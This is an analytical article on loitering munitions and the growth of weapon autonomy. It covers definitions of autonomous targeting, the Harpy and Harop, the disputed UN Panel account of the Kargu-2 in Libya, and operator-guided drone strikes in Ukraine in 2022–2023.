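# Loitering munitions and the growth of weapon autonomy on the battlefield

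## What loitering munitions are and which decisions they can take

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait or search over an area before diving into a target. Its warhead is inside the airframe, so a completed attack destroys the drone. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) trace the type to the 1980s, when Israel began developing the Harpy to hunt air-defence radars. Models light enough for an infantry platoon came later. Armed forces have used loitering munitions in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Bode and Watts count nearly 24 states producing them by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017.

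Commanders often know that an enemy radar or rocket launcher is somewhere in a district, but not exactly where it is or when it will be detectable. Because a loitering munition can circle for minutes or hours, they can launch it before they have found the target. During the flight, a person or software must choose which object the munition will hit, and most of the controversy over these weapons concerns that choice.

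### Neighbouring weapons

An ordinary cruise missile flies to coordinates that planners set in advance and explodes there, without searching for a target. Homing missiles search only briefly and over a small area. Their crews usually cannot call them back after launch, whereas the operator of a loitering munition often can.

A loitering munition is itself the projectile, whereas a reusable armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fires missiles and flies home. Bode and Watts quote the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who called the drone "not a projectile, but a projectile-carrying machine". Loitering munitions are also much cheaper. Some Reaper variants cost about $32 million, while Bode and Watts put the small Switchblade 300, made by the US company AeroVironment, at probably around $50,000, which is cheap enough for a platoon to have its own air strikes.

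A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot steers by live video from its camera. Many carry a charge and blow up on the target, so they are as expendable as loitering munitions. The main difference is that an FPV pilot normally flies the whole way by hand, while a loitering munition's onboard computer can do the flying. AeroVironment's marketing chief explained in 2020 that the operator of a Switchblade, the company's loitering munition, points the camera at something and the computer flies the aircraft there.

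One-way attack drones also destroy themselves on impact, but many, including the basic version of Iran's Shahed-136, function as slow, cheap cruise missiles. They fly straight to coordinates entered before take-off and do not loiter.

None of these borders is firm. An FPV pilot who hovers near a road until a truck comes past is loitering. A one-way attack drone with a camera and a radio link can look for a target at the end of its route. Crews can recover some loitering munitions that find no target, so those models are partly reusable. The international lawyer Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a homing missile changes character when its users widen the search area and let the seeker select any target in a class. It then works much like a radar-hunting loitering munition. The label "loitering munition" therefore doesn't specify who picks the target,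 and finding out requires examining each step of the attack.

### The steps of one attack

Air forces commonly divide an attack into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) recommend judging autonomy separately for each function, because the same degree of autonomy can be harmless at one stage and troubling at another. They are much less worried about software that follows a vehicle a soldier has already identified than about software that finds the vehicle itself.

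A slightly more detailed list of steps is useful for loitering munitions. The drone navigates to its area and searches it. Detecting means noticing that something stands out from the background. Classifying means determining what kind of thing it is, which a machine does by comparing sensor data with a target profile, a stored pattern such as a radar signal or the shape of a tank. Selecting means choosing this object rather than another one or none. Approving means permitting force against it. The remaining steps are tracking the object as it moves, striking it, and aborting if something has changed.

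Machines have had the most trouble with classification. Bode and Watts cite a 2017 assessment that most target-recognition software was "rather rudimentary", dependable only for large and distinctive objects such as tanks and radar installations, and easily confused by clutter, bad weather and decoys. That assessment is too old to show what machine vision can do in 2026. But even with good images, people are hard to classify, because whether a soldier may lawfully shoot someone depends on what that person is doing, and a fighter who is surrendering may look almost the same as one who is not.

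Target selection also involves several steps. Sari describes NATO's procedure, in which political leaders approve the sets of targets that planners may consider, analysts develop candidates, reviewers check that each is lawful, commanders rank them, and the crew confirms the object's identity just before firing. No weapon now in use performs all of these steps. An autonomous weapon takes over the last part, finding a particular object that fits a category people chose earlier and committing to hit it.

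The table shows how a person and the machine divide the nine steps in each of four modes of operation. Real weapons vary, and some mix the modes within one flight.

| Step | Remote piloting | Terminal guidance | Machine proposal with human approval | Autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Person, often with an autopilot's help | Person, until the lock | Machine, on a route or in an area a person set | Machine, in an area a person set |
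| Search | Person, by video | Person, by video | Machine, with a person watching | Machine |
| Detect | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Person | Person | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine, against a target profile |
| Select | Person | Person | Person, from the machine's suggestions | Machine |
| Approve | Person | Person, by locking on to the object | Person | Nobody approves the particular object; people set type, area and time before launch |
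| Track | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Strike | Person steers | Machine steers | Machine steers | Machine steers |
| Abort | Person, while the link works | Person, while the link works | Person, while the link works | Person, if there is a link and somebody is watching; some models break off when they lose the target's signal |

Terminal guidance and autonomous target selection have the same entries for tracking and striking because software flies the last stretch in both. Video of the final dive, whether from a bystander or the drone's own camera, may therefore look identical in the two cases. The difference is whether a person marked the target beforehand. This is a large part of why claims about autonomous attacks are so hard for outsiders to check.

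In the third mode, the table correctly lists a person as giving approval even if the operator confirms every suggestion within a second, so the entry doesn't show whether that person considered the decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which have a direct path from identifying a target to attacking it, from decision-support systems, which inform people at many stages of targeting. SIPRI adds that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how forces deploy the systems.

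### In, on and out of the loop

Diplomats and manufacturers usually describe human control with three terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until that person acts, "on the loop" if the person supervises the weapon and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets with no direct human involvement.

People use the middle term, "on the loop", inconsistently. Bode and Watts, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, apply it both to a person who approves targets found by the machine and to a person who has a few seconds to veto an attack. Makers of loitering munitions advertise the approval arrangement as "in" the loop. The two arrangements differ a great deal when something fails. If jamming cuts the radio link just after the drone has found an object, a drone that needs approval will not strike, but one whose operator only has a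 veto will. The names of the four modes avoid this confusion, and a weapon with only a human veto belongs under autonomous target selection, with supervision.

The same weapon can also move between modes without any visible change. A drone that proposes targets for approval already carries the camera, processor, recognition software, tracker and dive guidance that a drone selecting its own targets needs. The only difference may be whether the program waits for a confirmation signal, which a manufacturer or user may be able to change with a setting or an update. Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions and that no inspector can tell from the outside how far it depends on human input. Arms control therefore cannot rely on counting autonomous weapons the way the superpowers counted missiles.

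The Turkish Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with rotors, is the standard example. Its maker, STM, once advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it autonomously, STM replied that an operator performs its missions in full. Bode and Watts read the earlier advertising as a sign of a latent capability, one that exists in the weapon whether or not anyone has switched it on. They also quote AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, who said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Both companies had a commercial interest in promoting their weapons. Their statements are decent evidence that full autonomy would require little further technical work, but poor evidence that any army has used it.

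### Two definitions and a column of tanks

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on weapon autonomy classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. It separately classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

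The other influential definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors matches a generalised target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will fall. A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines and "certain 'loitering' munitions" as autonomous weapons, but excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

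Lundgren and Wood treat the two definitions as versions of one "standard view". They find it too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, as well as anything built on modern AI. They want drafters to start with a base definition and add the functions, target class and degree of autonomy at issue. Their criticism is fair, but the two wordings also classify some weapons differently, and loitering munitions are borderline cases.

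Suppose an officer sees six tanks on a road in a reconnaissance feed and launches a munition that can recognise tanks, intending to hit any one of the six. When the munition arrives, its software identifies the fourth vehicle as a tank, and the munition dives on it.

Under the American definition, this is plausibly a semi-autonomous weapon because the officer selected a specific target group. Under the ICRC's definition, it looks autonomous because the officer did not choose the fourth tank, and a general profile of tanks triggered the strike. The ICRC's list of autonomous weapons includes sensor-fused munitions, which also strike when their sensors find a match. A defender of the American reading could reply that the column was the defined target, so the disagreement is about whether choosing a group counts as choosing its members.

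The two definitions agree if the example changes slightly. If the officer had marked the fourth tank and the munition had merely followed it, the munition would not count as autonomous under either definition. It would count as autonomous under both if the officer had seen no column and had sent it to look for any tank within fifty square kilometres. The June 2026 draft text from the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva, is closer to the American definition. Sari reports that the draft excludes a weapon when the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

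How much this matters depends on what can change before the munition arrives. The United States told the Geneva group in 2025 that users of missiles that lock on after launch generally fire them when they expect the seeker to find the intended target. That expectation is reasonable for six tanks alone on a road, but it weakens the longer the munition flies and the more other vehicles could drive into view.

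### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to loitering munitions as it does to any other weapon, and three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires the attacker to take every feasible step to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm would be too great.

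These duties apply to different steps in the table. Distinction depends mainly on classification. Proportionality belongs to approval, because somebody has to weigh the military advantage of a particular strike in a particular place against the civilian harm it is likely to cause. Precaution applies throughout the attack and includes the ability to abort it.

The first duty is much easier to meet for some targets than for others. A tank or a military radar is a military object by its nature and will still be one in an hour. A house or a pickup truck becomes a lawful target only through its purpose or use, and may stop being one. People are harder still, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is protected from attack, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC concludes that stored profiles are difficult, perhaps impossible, to reconcile with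 distinction when the targets are human beings. Of the 24 models of loitering munition that Bode and Watts catalogued, 14 had target profiles for people, and makers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. These are intended uses, and most of the models come with an operator who, according to the makers, authorises the strike.

Lawyers disagree about when the attacker must carry out these checks if the machine selects the target. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere and at any time while it is active. Such a judgement is possible only under tight limits on target type, place and duration. According to Bode and Watts, current anti-personnel models can stay airborne for between 15 minutes and six hours, so on the ICRC's view a judgement made at launch might have to remain valid for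 up to six hours.

Sari argues that nobody can finish checking a target at launch, because the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon will strike, and nobody yet knows which one that is. Proportionality can't be fully weighed at launch either, since that requires a target already verified as military. If he is right, part of the legal check happens inside the weapon during flight, and states will have to decide how much of it a machine may perform. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgement. Sari seems to describe more accurately how such an attack unfolds, but the ICRC's position seems more useful as an instruction to a commander, who can still shrink the area, shorten the flight or decline to launch.

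### Three claims about creeping autonomy

Critics of these weapons often describe creeping autonomy, in which humans gradually lose control through small technical changes that nobody debates as a matter of principle. Bode and Watts make the most detailed case that this is happening with loitering munitions. Their argument contains three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

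The simplest claim about growing autonomy is that tasks move from people to machines. One can test this by comparing who performed each task in the table for weapons used in combat at different dates. The claim would fail if newer weapons left the same tasks with people or handed some back. The early Harpy selects its own radar targets, whereas many of its successors carry cameras and, according to their makers, wait for an operator's authorisation. The class as a whole therefore did not move steadily from manual to autonomous, and the claim has to be limited to later changes among the camera-guided weapons. Brochures are not enough to confirm or refute it, because an advertised mode does not move a task from people to machines until someone uses it in combat.

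Human control may weaken even where an operator still approves each strike, because the operator has less time, a worse view of the situation, more drones to watch, or too much faith in the software. Bode and Watts warn that control may become "more nominal than meaningful", partly through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Evidence that operators have time to look, reject wrong suggestions and abort attacks when civilians appear would count against this claim. A high approval rate would prove little by itself, since good software would also produce one. The share of bad suggestions that operators catch would be more informative, but armies do not usually publish it. Automation could even improve control, since a pilot who no longer has to steer through the last seconds of a dive might have more attention left for checking the target beforehand.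 Bode and Watts acknowledge that public information leaves the quality of control in actual operations largely unknown, so for now the claim is a reasonable suspicion.

The remaining claim is that governments and armed forces are accepting a lower standard of control. Bode and Watts contend that the use of loitering munitions has set precedents for what counts as acceptable control, and that these have "neither been openly acknowledged nor scrutinised". This claim is hard to refute because silence counts as evidence for it, even though a government may be silent only because it does not know what a distant unit did. A fairer test would require a record of an earlier standard, and later practice below it that the same governments defended or knowingly tolerated. The ICRC's description of established practice can serve as a baseline. It found that forces typically use autonomous weapons against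 missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The claim would be weaker if governments kept their rules at that level or tightened them, if legal reviewers rejected weapons, if commanders disabled autonomous modes they did not trust, or if states objected when others allowed less control.

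## From radar-hunting weapons to Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, 1980s to 2021

Some analysts call Israel's Harpy the first loitering munition. It attacks only radars. According to the ICRC, radars are among the few kinds of target against which armed forces regularly use autonomous weapons. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy for the Israeli military in the 1980s and 1990s, as air defences became more sophisticated, and later sold it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) cites IAI's figures of 200 kilometres for its range and nine hours for its endurance.

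### How the Harpy attacks a radar

An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and its transmissions reveal where it is. The Harpy has no camera, but it has a radio-frequency seeker, a receiver that picks up these signals and guides the munition towards their source. Before launch, the crew enters a route or coordinates for a loitering area and specifies the frequency bands of the radars to attack. The munition launches from a canister on a truck, flies to the area by itself and circles there while its seeker compares incoming signals with the stored bands. If a signal matches, the Harpy follows it down until it hits the radar.

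No operator approves the Harpy's dive. Bode and Watts quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that the person launching a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area, but "the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it targets". If the signal disappears, for instance because the crew has switched off the radar, the munition breaks off the attack and goes back to circling.

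The Harpy therefore selects its own targets, yet it caused much less alarm than the Turkish Kargu-2 did in 2021, largely because its target profile is narrow. A military radar is a military object by its nature, and its transmissions identify it. Matching a frequency is also far easier for a machine than recognising a vehicle or a person in a camera image. Kelsey Atherton, a journalist cited by Bode and Watts, contrasts attacks on clearly specified military equipment with the use of the same tools to hunt people, which raises "a profound question of responsibility and the laws of war".

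This reasoning works better for distinction than for proportionality. A radar parked beside a block of flats gives off the same signal as one in the desert, and a munition without a camera cannot detect the difference. The crew has to judge the risk to bystanders at launch, up to nine hours before the strike. The Harpy may also have drawn little controversy partly because outsiders know so little about its use. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has ever fielded it in an autonomous mode.

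### The Harop puts an operator back

IAI began work on a successor, the Harop, in the late 1990s and showed it publicly in 2009. The two weapons have the same advertised range and endurance, but the Harop carries daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way radio link. According to IAI, the Harop flies itself to a holding area and circles. An operator at a ground station then directs it to the target area, watches the video, selects a target and orders the attack. Software tracks the target during the dive. The operator can call off the dive and attack again with the same munition.

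Bode and Watts count four points at which a Harop operator can exercise control. The operator sets the holding area, can redirect the munition in flight, inspects the target before authorising an attack, and can abort if the situation changes. The crew of an original Harpy can only set the holding area, although by 2000 IAI was developing a radio link so that operators could designate targets remotely.

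Some analysts instead describe the Harop as a weapon that homes in on radars with no human intervention. Watts and Bode cite these descriptions and classify the Harop as an anti-radiation system, a weapon that attacks radars, but they list only cameras among its sensors. A munition needs a radio-frequency seeker to follow a radar's signal. Either the analysts have mistakenly attributed the Harpy's method to its successor, or some Harops have equipment that IAI does not advertise.

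| Weapon | Date | Main sensor | Who selects the target, as makers or analysts describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Developed in the 1980s and 1990s | Radio-frequency seeker | Machine |
| Harop | First shown in 2009 | Cameras | Operator, by video |
| Kargu-2 | In Turkish service since 2018 | Cameras | Before the Libya controversy, "both autonomous and manual modes"; afterwards, operator only |
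| Mini Harpy | Announced in 2019 | Radio-frequency seeker and cameras | Machine for transmitting radars, operator for other targets |

These dates show that decisions did not pass steadily from people to machines, and the likeliest explanation is technical. A machine can classify a transmitting radar easily but a truck or a building only with difficulty, so weapons meant for such targets as trucks and buildings needed a person to look at the picture. The Mini Harpy supports this explanation because it reportedly works on its own against targets that transmit but depends on an operator for other targets. If the explanation is right, the return of operators is weak evidence that makers or armies were showing restraint, and better image recognition would remove the main reason for keeping operators.

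The range of targets widened steadily. From the early 2010s, after years of counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan, manufacturers concentrated on small models for infantry and special forces, with fragmentation warheads for use against people. American special forces reportedly used the Switchblade 300 in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Work on radar-hunting weapons also continued. Taiwan put its own, the Chien Hsiang, into production in late 2019 and planned to build 104. Analysts call it a near-copy of the Harpy, but its developer says the resemblance is coincidental.

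### Twenty-four models on paper

Three Israeli weapons and one Turkish weapon are too few to support claims about loitering munitions in general. Watts and Bode's catalogue covers 24 models from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. They chose models from established makers, models from newer makers in countries such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had been used in combat. They also included some that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow. They left out Iranian models such as the Shahed-136, partly because they lacked data and partly because they doubted that these were loitering munitions. The sample is therefore useful for seeing what makers offer, but not for estimating the makeup of the world's stockpiles.

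For each model, the two researchers gathered brochures, ministry press releases, news reports, earlier databases and social media posts. Where they could, they started with documents from manufacturers and defence ministries. Each entry has separate headings for autonomous attack, human control over targeting and autonomous flight, which avoids the common mistake of treating a drone that flies itself as one that picks its own targets.

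All 24 models appear to have some automatic navigation. Many can also follow a target automatically once an operator has marked it. Makers or other sources describe some form of target or object recognition software for at least eight, including the Kargu-2, Russia's KUB-BLA and both versions of the Switchblade. Makers advertise most of the 24 as requiring an operator's approval for a strike, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

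Bode and Watts conclude from this that the munitions they examined "appear to have a latent capability" to find and strike targets without further human intervention. The evidence supports that for only some of the models. A munition that navigates by itself and follows a marked vehicle still needs software to find the vehicle in the first place, and the catalogue has signs of such software for only a third of the sample. The other sixteen may have it, since makers do not advertise everything, but their entries contain little evidence of it.

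Much of the difficulty comes from the word "autonomous". Poland's WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but the mode applies to targets that somebody has already selected, so it is terminal guidance. The Israeli company Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". The Australian maker DefendTex has promised that its systems will never attack without a person's authorisation, yet its Drone40 is among the eight models with reported recognition software. The promise and the report are compatible if the software only makes suggestions, but a brochure is not enough to establish that.

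Makers also have reasons to overstate or understate their weapons' autonomy. According to evidence given to a British parliamentary committee and quoted by Bode and Watts, companies play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down before international bodies such as the United Nations. Brochures also don't cover the rules of engagement under which soldiers operate the weapons. Watts and Bode, who had not watched tests or used the weapons, ask readers to treat their entries as indicative rather than definite.

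The catalogue and its accompanying report disagree on some basic facts. The catalogue gives the Harpy's weight as 114 kilograms and the report gives 130, a difference that hardly matters here. The catalogue also lists cameras on the Chien Hsiang, while the report describes it as having none. This discrepancy matters for human control, because an operator can check a target by eye only if the weapon has a camera.

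### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

The Harop may have first been used in combat in April 2016 in Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought repeatedly. Armenian defence ministry spokesman Artsrun Hovhannisyan told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers and killed seven. Azerbaijani forces also reportedly used Harops against artillery positions and air defences.

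The report of the bus comes from one side in the fighting. If it is accurate, the Harop's camera made possible an attack that a Harpy could not have carried out, because a bus has no radar. The lawfulness of the strike would have depended on who the passengers were and what the operator knew about them, and no stored profile of a bus contains that information. The camera allowed a person to approve each attack, but it also allowed attacks on targets that the person could much more easily misjudge.

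In the larger war of September to November 2020, Azerbaijan used Harops to destroy Armenian air-defence systems. Its forces also had two smaller Israeli designs, the SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K. In 2016, the Israeli company Aeronautics had agreed to let its joint venture in Azerbaijan build the Orbiter 1K. Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani foreign-policy adviser, said the Harop had been very effective against the Armenian military, but he was speaking for a government that had bought the weapon and was using it. Armenia's loss of air defences is more concrete evidence, though how much the Harop contributed is unclear because Azerbaijan was also flying Turkish Bayraktar TB2 armed drones.

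Most likely, Azerbaijani operators picked the air-defence systems by video and the munitions then steered themselves into them. The researcher Joël Postma, in a 2021 article that Bode and Watts cite, describes the Harop as "manually targeted through an electro-optical sensor", meaning its camera. IAI describes the targeting the same way. The catalogue lists eight models with reported recognition software, and the Harop is not one of them.

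This remains an inference from the weapon's design. Bode and Watts caution that outsiders cannot verify whether or when crews use the Harop in manual or autonomous mode. It is also unclear how long operators looked at the picture, how good it was, or how often they called off a dive. The war is good evidence that loitering munitions can help break up an air defence, but not that they chose their own targets.

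### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The claim that a loitering munition had chosen its own human targets came from Libya. In 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo for the Security Council, described in a 548-page report how Turkish weapons and advisers had helped the Tripoli government push Haftar's forces back.

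The relevant paragraph first describes an offensive that the government announced on 27 March 2020. Turkish-supplied frigates and anti-aircraft guns kept Haftar's aircraft away, Turkish drones and signals intelligence located his units, and howitzers and rockets hit his tanks and artillery. The Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down" and attacked from a distance by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It gave the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions" as examples of the latter.

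The Panel caused most of the controversy with its next sentence, which described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". In the following paragraph, the Panel added that retreating units suffered "continual harassment" from armed drones and autonomous weapons.

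The Panel clearly regarded the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon, but it did not establish that one had selected and attacked anyone by itself. Its use of the word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted armed drones carried out the attacks on the convoys. There may also have been other types of loitering munition in Libya. A photograph from April 2020 shows a dismantled Polish Warmate there, but Bode and Watts could not determine who had operated it.

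The sentence about programming is also ambiguous. A munition can attack without a radio link in at least three ways: fly to coordinates its crew entered before launch, follow a target an operator marked before the link failed, or search for a target itself. Only the last is autonomous target selection. The word "find" suggests this third meaning, since a weapon flying to fixed coordinates does not need to find a target, and it is the best evidence in the text for an autonomous attack. But the Panel used the word to describe a capability, and it described no particular strike in which the weapon had found its own target.

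Crews had a plausible reason to use such a setting. The Panel listed an anti-drone gun, which it had identified on 20 March 2020, among the equipment that reached Haftar's side. Such guns usually jam a drone's radio link, so a munition that could finish its attack without the link would have been useful. This makes it more believable that crews set the weapon as the Panel described, but it does not show which of the three methods they used.

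The Panel gave no date or place for any Kargu-2 strike and did not say that one had killed anyone. Bode and Watts connect the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" with the battle as a whole. In context, the phrase seems to refer to losses of the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system used by Haftar's forces. The Panel's paragraph on the fighting also gives little evidence about the Kargu-2. It refers readers to an annex with an infographic on the weapon, and its one reference to a confidential source follows a sentence about jamming.

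The Panel's job helps explain these gaps. It was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it needed to show that Turkey had sent the weapon to Libya, and how a crew had used it mattered less. In its table of violations, the Panel holds Turkey responsible for transferring the Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020. The table also lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April. Hardly anyone noticed the Harpy, although its ability to select targets without an operator is much better documented.

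### The maker's reply

STM rejected the story in June 2021. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". A spokesperson called the information the Panel had used "speculative, unverified". Güleryüz also said STM's technology served mostly for navigation and for "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles", so by his own account the software could classify people.

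In a promotional video from April 2018, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" and showed it detecting a parked pick-up truck and then striking it. Other material from before the controversy mentioned deep-learning algorithms. STM later dropped the word "autonomous" from the product's description and claimed autonomy only for navigation. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed the wording but not the weapon, and they take this as a sign that the company no longer thought it acceptable to advertise an autonomous weapon.

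They also argue that STM's denial explicitly contradicts its earlier marketing. That is fair about the advertised "autonomous" mode, but some of the earlier claims were weaker than they sounded. The 2018 video advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which requires a person to have chosen the location. The drone could also detect a truck on video and still wait for an operator's approval. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate in 2018 and a reputational reason to back away from its claims in 2021, so neither version establishes what the Kargu-2 could do in Libya.

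### How a paragraph became a first killing

The Panel's report is dated March 2021, but the press did not cover it until late May and June. Most reporters included the main caveats. In the New York Times article *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, Maria Cramer noted that the Panel had not said whether there were casualties. The United Nations declined her request for comment on the report. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the incident would be the debut of killer robots "if confirmed".

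Headline writers were less careful. Joe Hernandez made clear in his story for the American broadcaster NPR, also carried by the San Diego station KPBS (2021), that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death. But NPR's headline described "A Military Drone with a Mind of Its Own", and the story's web address contains the words "first battlefield killing". The Independent used the more cautious headline *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. The website IFL Science left out the "may" and stated that a drone had hunted down humans "Without Command For First Time".

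The idea of a historic first seems to have come largely from a conditional sentence. Hernandez quoted Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, who had written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone. Readers who missed the "if" would believe in a killing that nobody had reported. To reach that conclusion from the Panel's text, they would also have to assume that the Kargu-2, rather than a piloted drone, had hit the convoys, and that its crew had let it search for its own targets.

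Calling Libya a "first" was also doubtful, because Azerbaijan had probably used a loitering munition, the Harop, four years earlier, and autonomous weapons such as mines are far older. A machine using image recognition to select and attack people would have been new and important, but the Panel's two sentences are not enough to show that this happened.

Later accounts did not always include these doubts. The ICRC's online casebook titles its entry on the episode *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, without marking the use as alleged. The entry does reproduce a commentary that quotes the Panel's passage, so readers of the full entry can judge the wording for themselves.

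### Why the mode does not show from outside

If a Kargu-2 hit a pick-up truck in a retreating convoy, a survivor would describe a small aircraft with four rotors that dived and exploded. The description would be much the same however the weapon was controlled. An operator might have steered it by video all the way, or marked the truck and let the tracker finish the attack after the link failed. If the truck had stopped, the crew might have entered its coordinates. The software might also have searched a stretch of road and matched the truck to a stored profile.

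Wreckage, which investigators have since examined in Ukraine, does not help much either. It can show what a weapon was capable of, but the hardware is the same in every mode, so it rarely shows which mode was active unless the memory survives. Radio monitoring can rule out some possibilities. If the operator sent no signal during the whole flight, nobody was steering, but the weapon may still have been flying to coordinates that a person chose. A live link proves even less, because it may have carried video back to the operator while the software selected the target.

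It is much easier to determine how an original Harpy found its target. It has a radio-frequency seeker and no camera, so an investigator who finds one in the ruins of a radar can be fairly confident that it homed in on the radar's emissions. Investigators can't have the same confidence about munitions with cameras and radio links, because one airframe can operate in several modes.

The force that launched the weapon holds most of the evidence that would settle a case like Libya. A control-station log could show whether and when an operator marked the truck. Mission orders and the software settings at launch would show whether the crew had allowed the munition to search for targets on its own, and the crew could be interviewed. The Panel cited no such evidence for the Kargu-2. STM's statements about how the weapon is supposed to work do not establish what a particular crew did with it in 2020.

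## Operator-guided strikes in large numbers in Ukraine, 2022 and 2023

Expendable drones in Ukraine are much better documented than the Kargu-2 in Libya. Both armies and their supporters posted strike videos, Ukrainian specialists took captured weapons apart, and volunteers counted the strikes they could see. Most of this evidence suggests that people chose the targets. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed the war from February 2022 to September 2023 in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). She thought most of these drones probably either had a human operator or flew to preset coordinates, and she found reports of autonomous capabilities hard to verify.

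Far more drones were used in Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 than in earlier wars, but tasks were still divided between operator and weapon in a familiar way. First-person-view (FPV) drones spread fastest. A pilot steers them all the way to impact, so they leave more of the attack to a person than the Harop did in 2009.

### Four weapons, only some of which loitered

| Weapon | Did it loiter? | Who chose the target | Unit cost, according to CNAS |
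|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 (Russian) | Yes, it could stay up for about 40 minutes | Usually a scout drone's crew and a commander, then the Lancet's pilot by video | $35,000 |
| Switchblade 300 (American, used by Ukraine) | Yes, for up to 15 minutes | Operator, by video | At least $6,000 |
| Shahed-136, or Geran-2 (Iranian design, used by Russia) | No | Whoever set the coordinates before launch | $20,000 to $30,000 |
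| FPV drone (both sides) | Not by design, though a pilot could hover and wait | Pilot, often after a scout drone had found the target | $400 to $700 |

The Russian company ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov group, unveiled the Lancet in 2019. A pilot guides it using live video from its nose, according to a British defence ministry update reported by Forces News. It can stay in the air for 40 minutes. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Spencer Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, gives its advertised range as about 40 kilometres and its top speed as 80 to 110 kilometres an hour. At those speeds, a Lancet needs 22 to 30 minutes to reach a target at full range, which leaves 10 to 18 minutes to find it. Crews therefore had good reason to search with another drone. Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?* notes that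 some Lancets did their own scouting, which saved the time needed to launch another aircraft.

Ukraine had no comparable weapon in large numbers. Its special forces used the small Switchblade 300 mainly against exposed troops. If the operator finds no target within 15 minutes, the warhead disarms and the drone crashes. Russian jamming reportedly often triggered this safety feature. CNAS estimates that a Switchblade 300 costs at least $6,000, far less than the $50,000 or so that Bode and Watts thought probable. The lower figure may cover only the munition, and the higher one the launcher and controls as well.

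The larger Switchblade 600, built to attack armour, began reaching Ukraine near the end of 2022. According to AeroVironment material that Watts and Bode cite, a person must complete an arming sequence before it can strike, and the operator can call off an attack and start again. CNAS found few reports of how it performed in combat.

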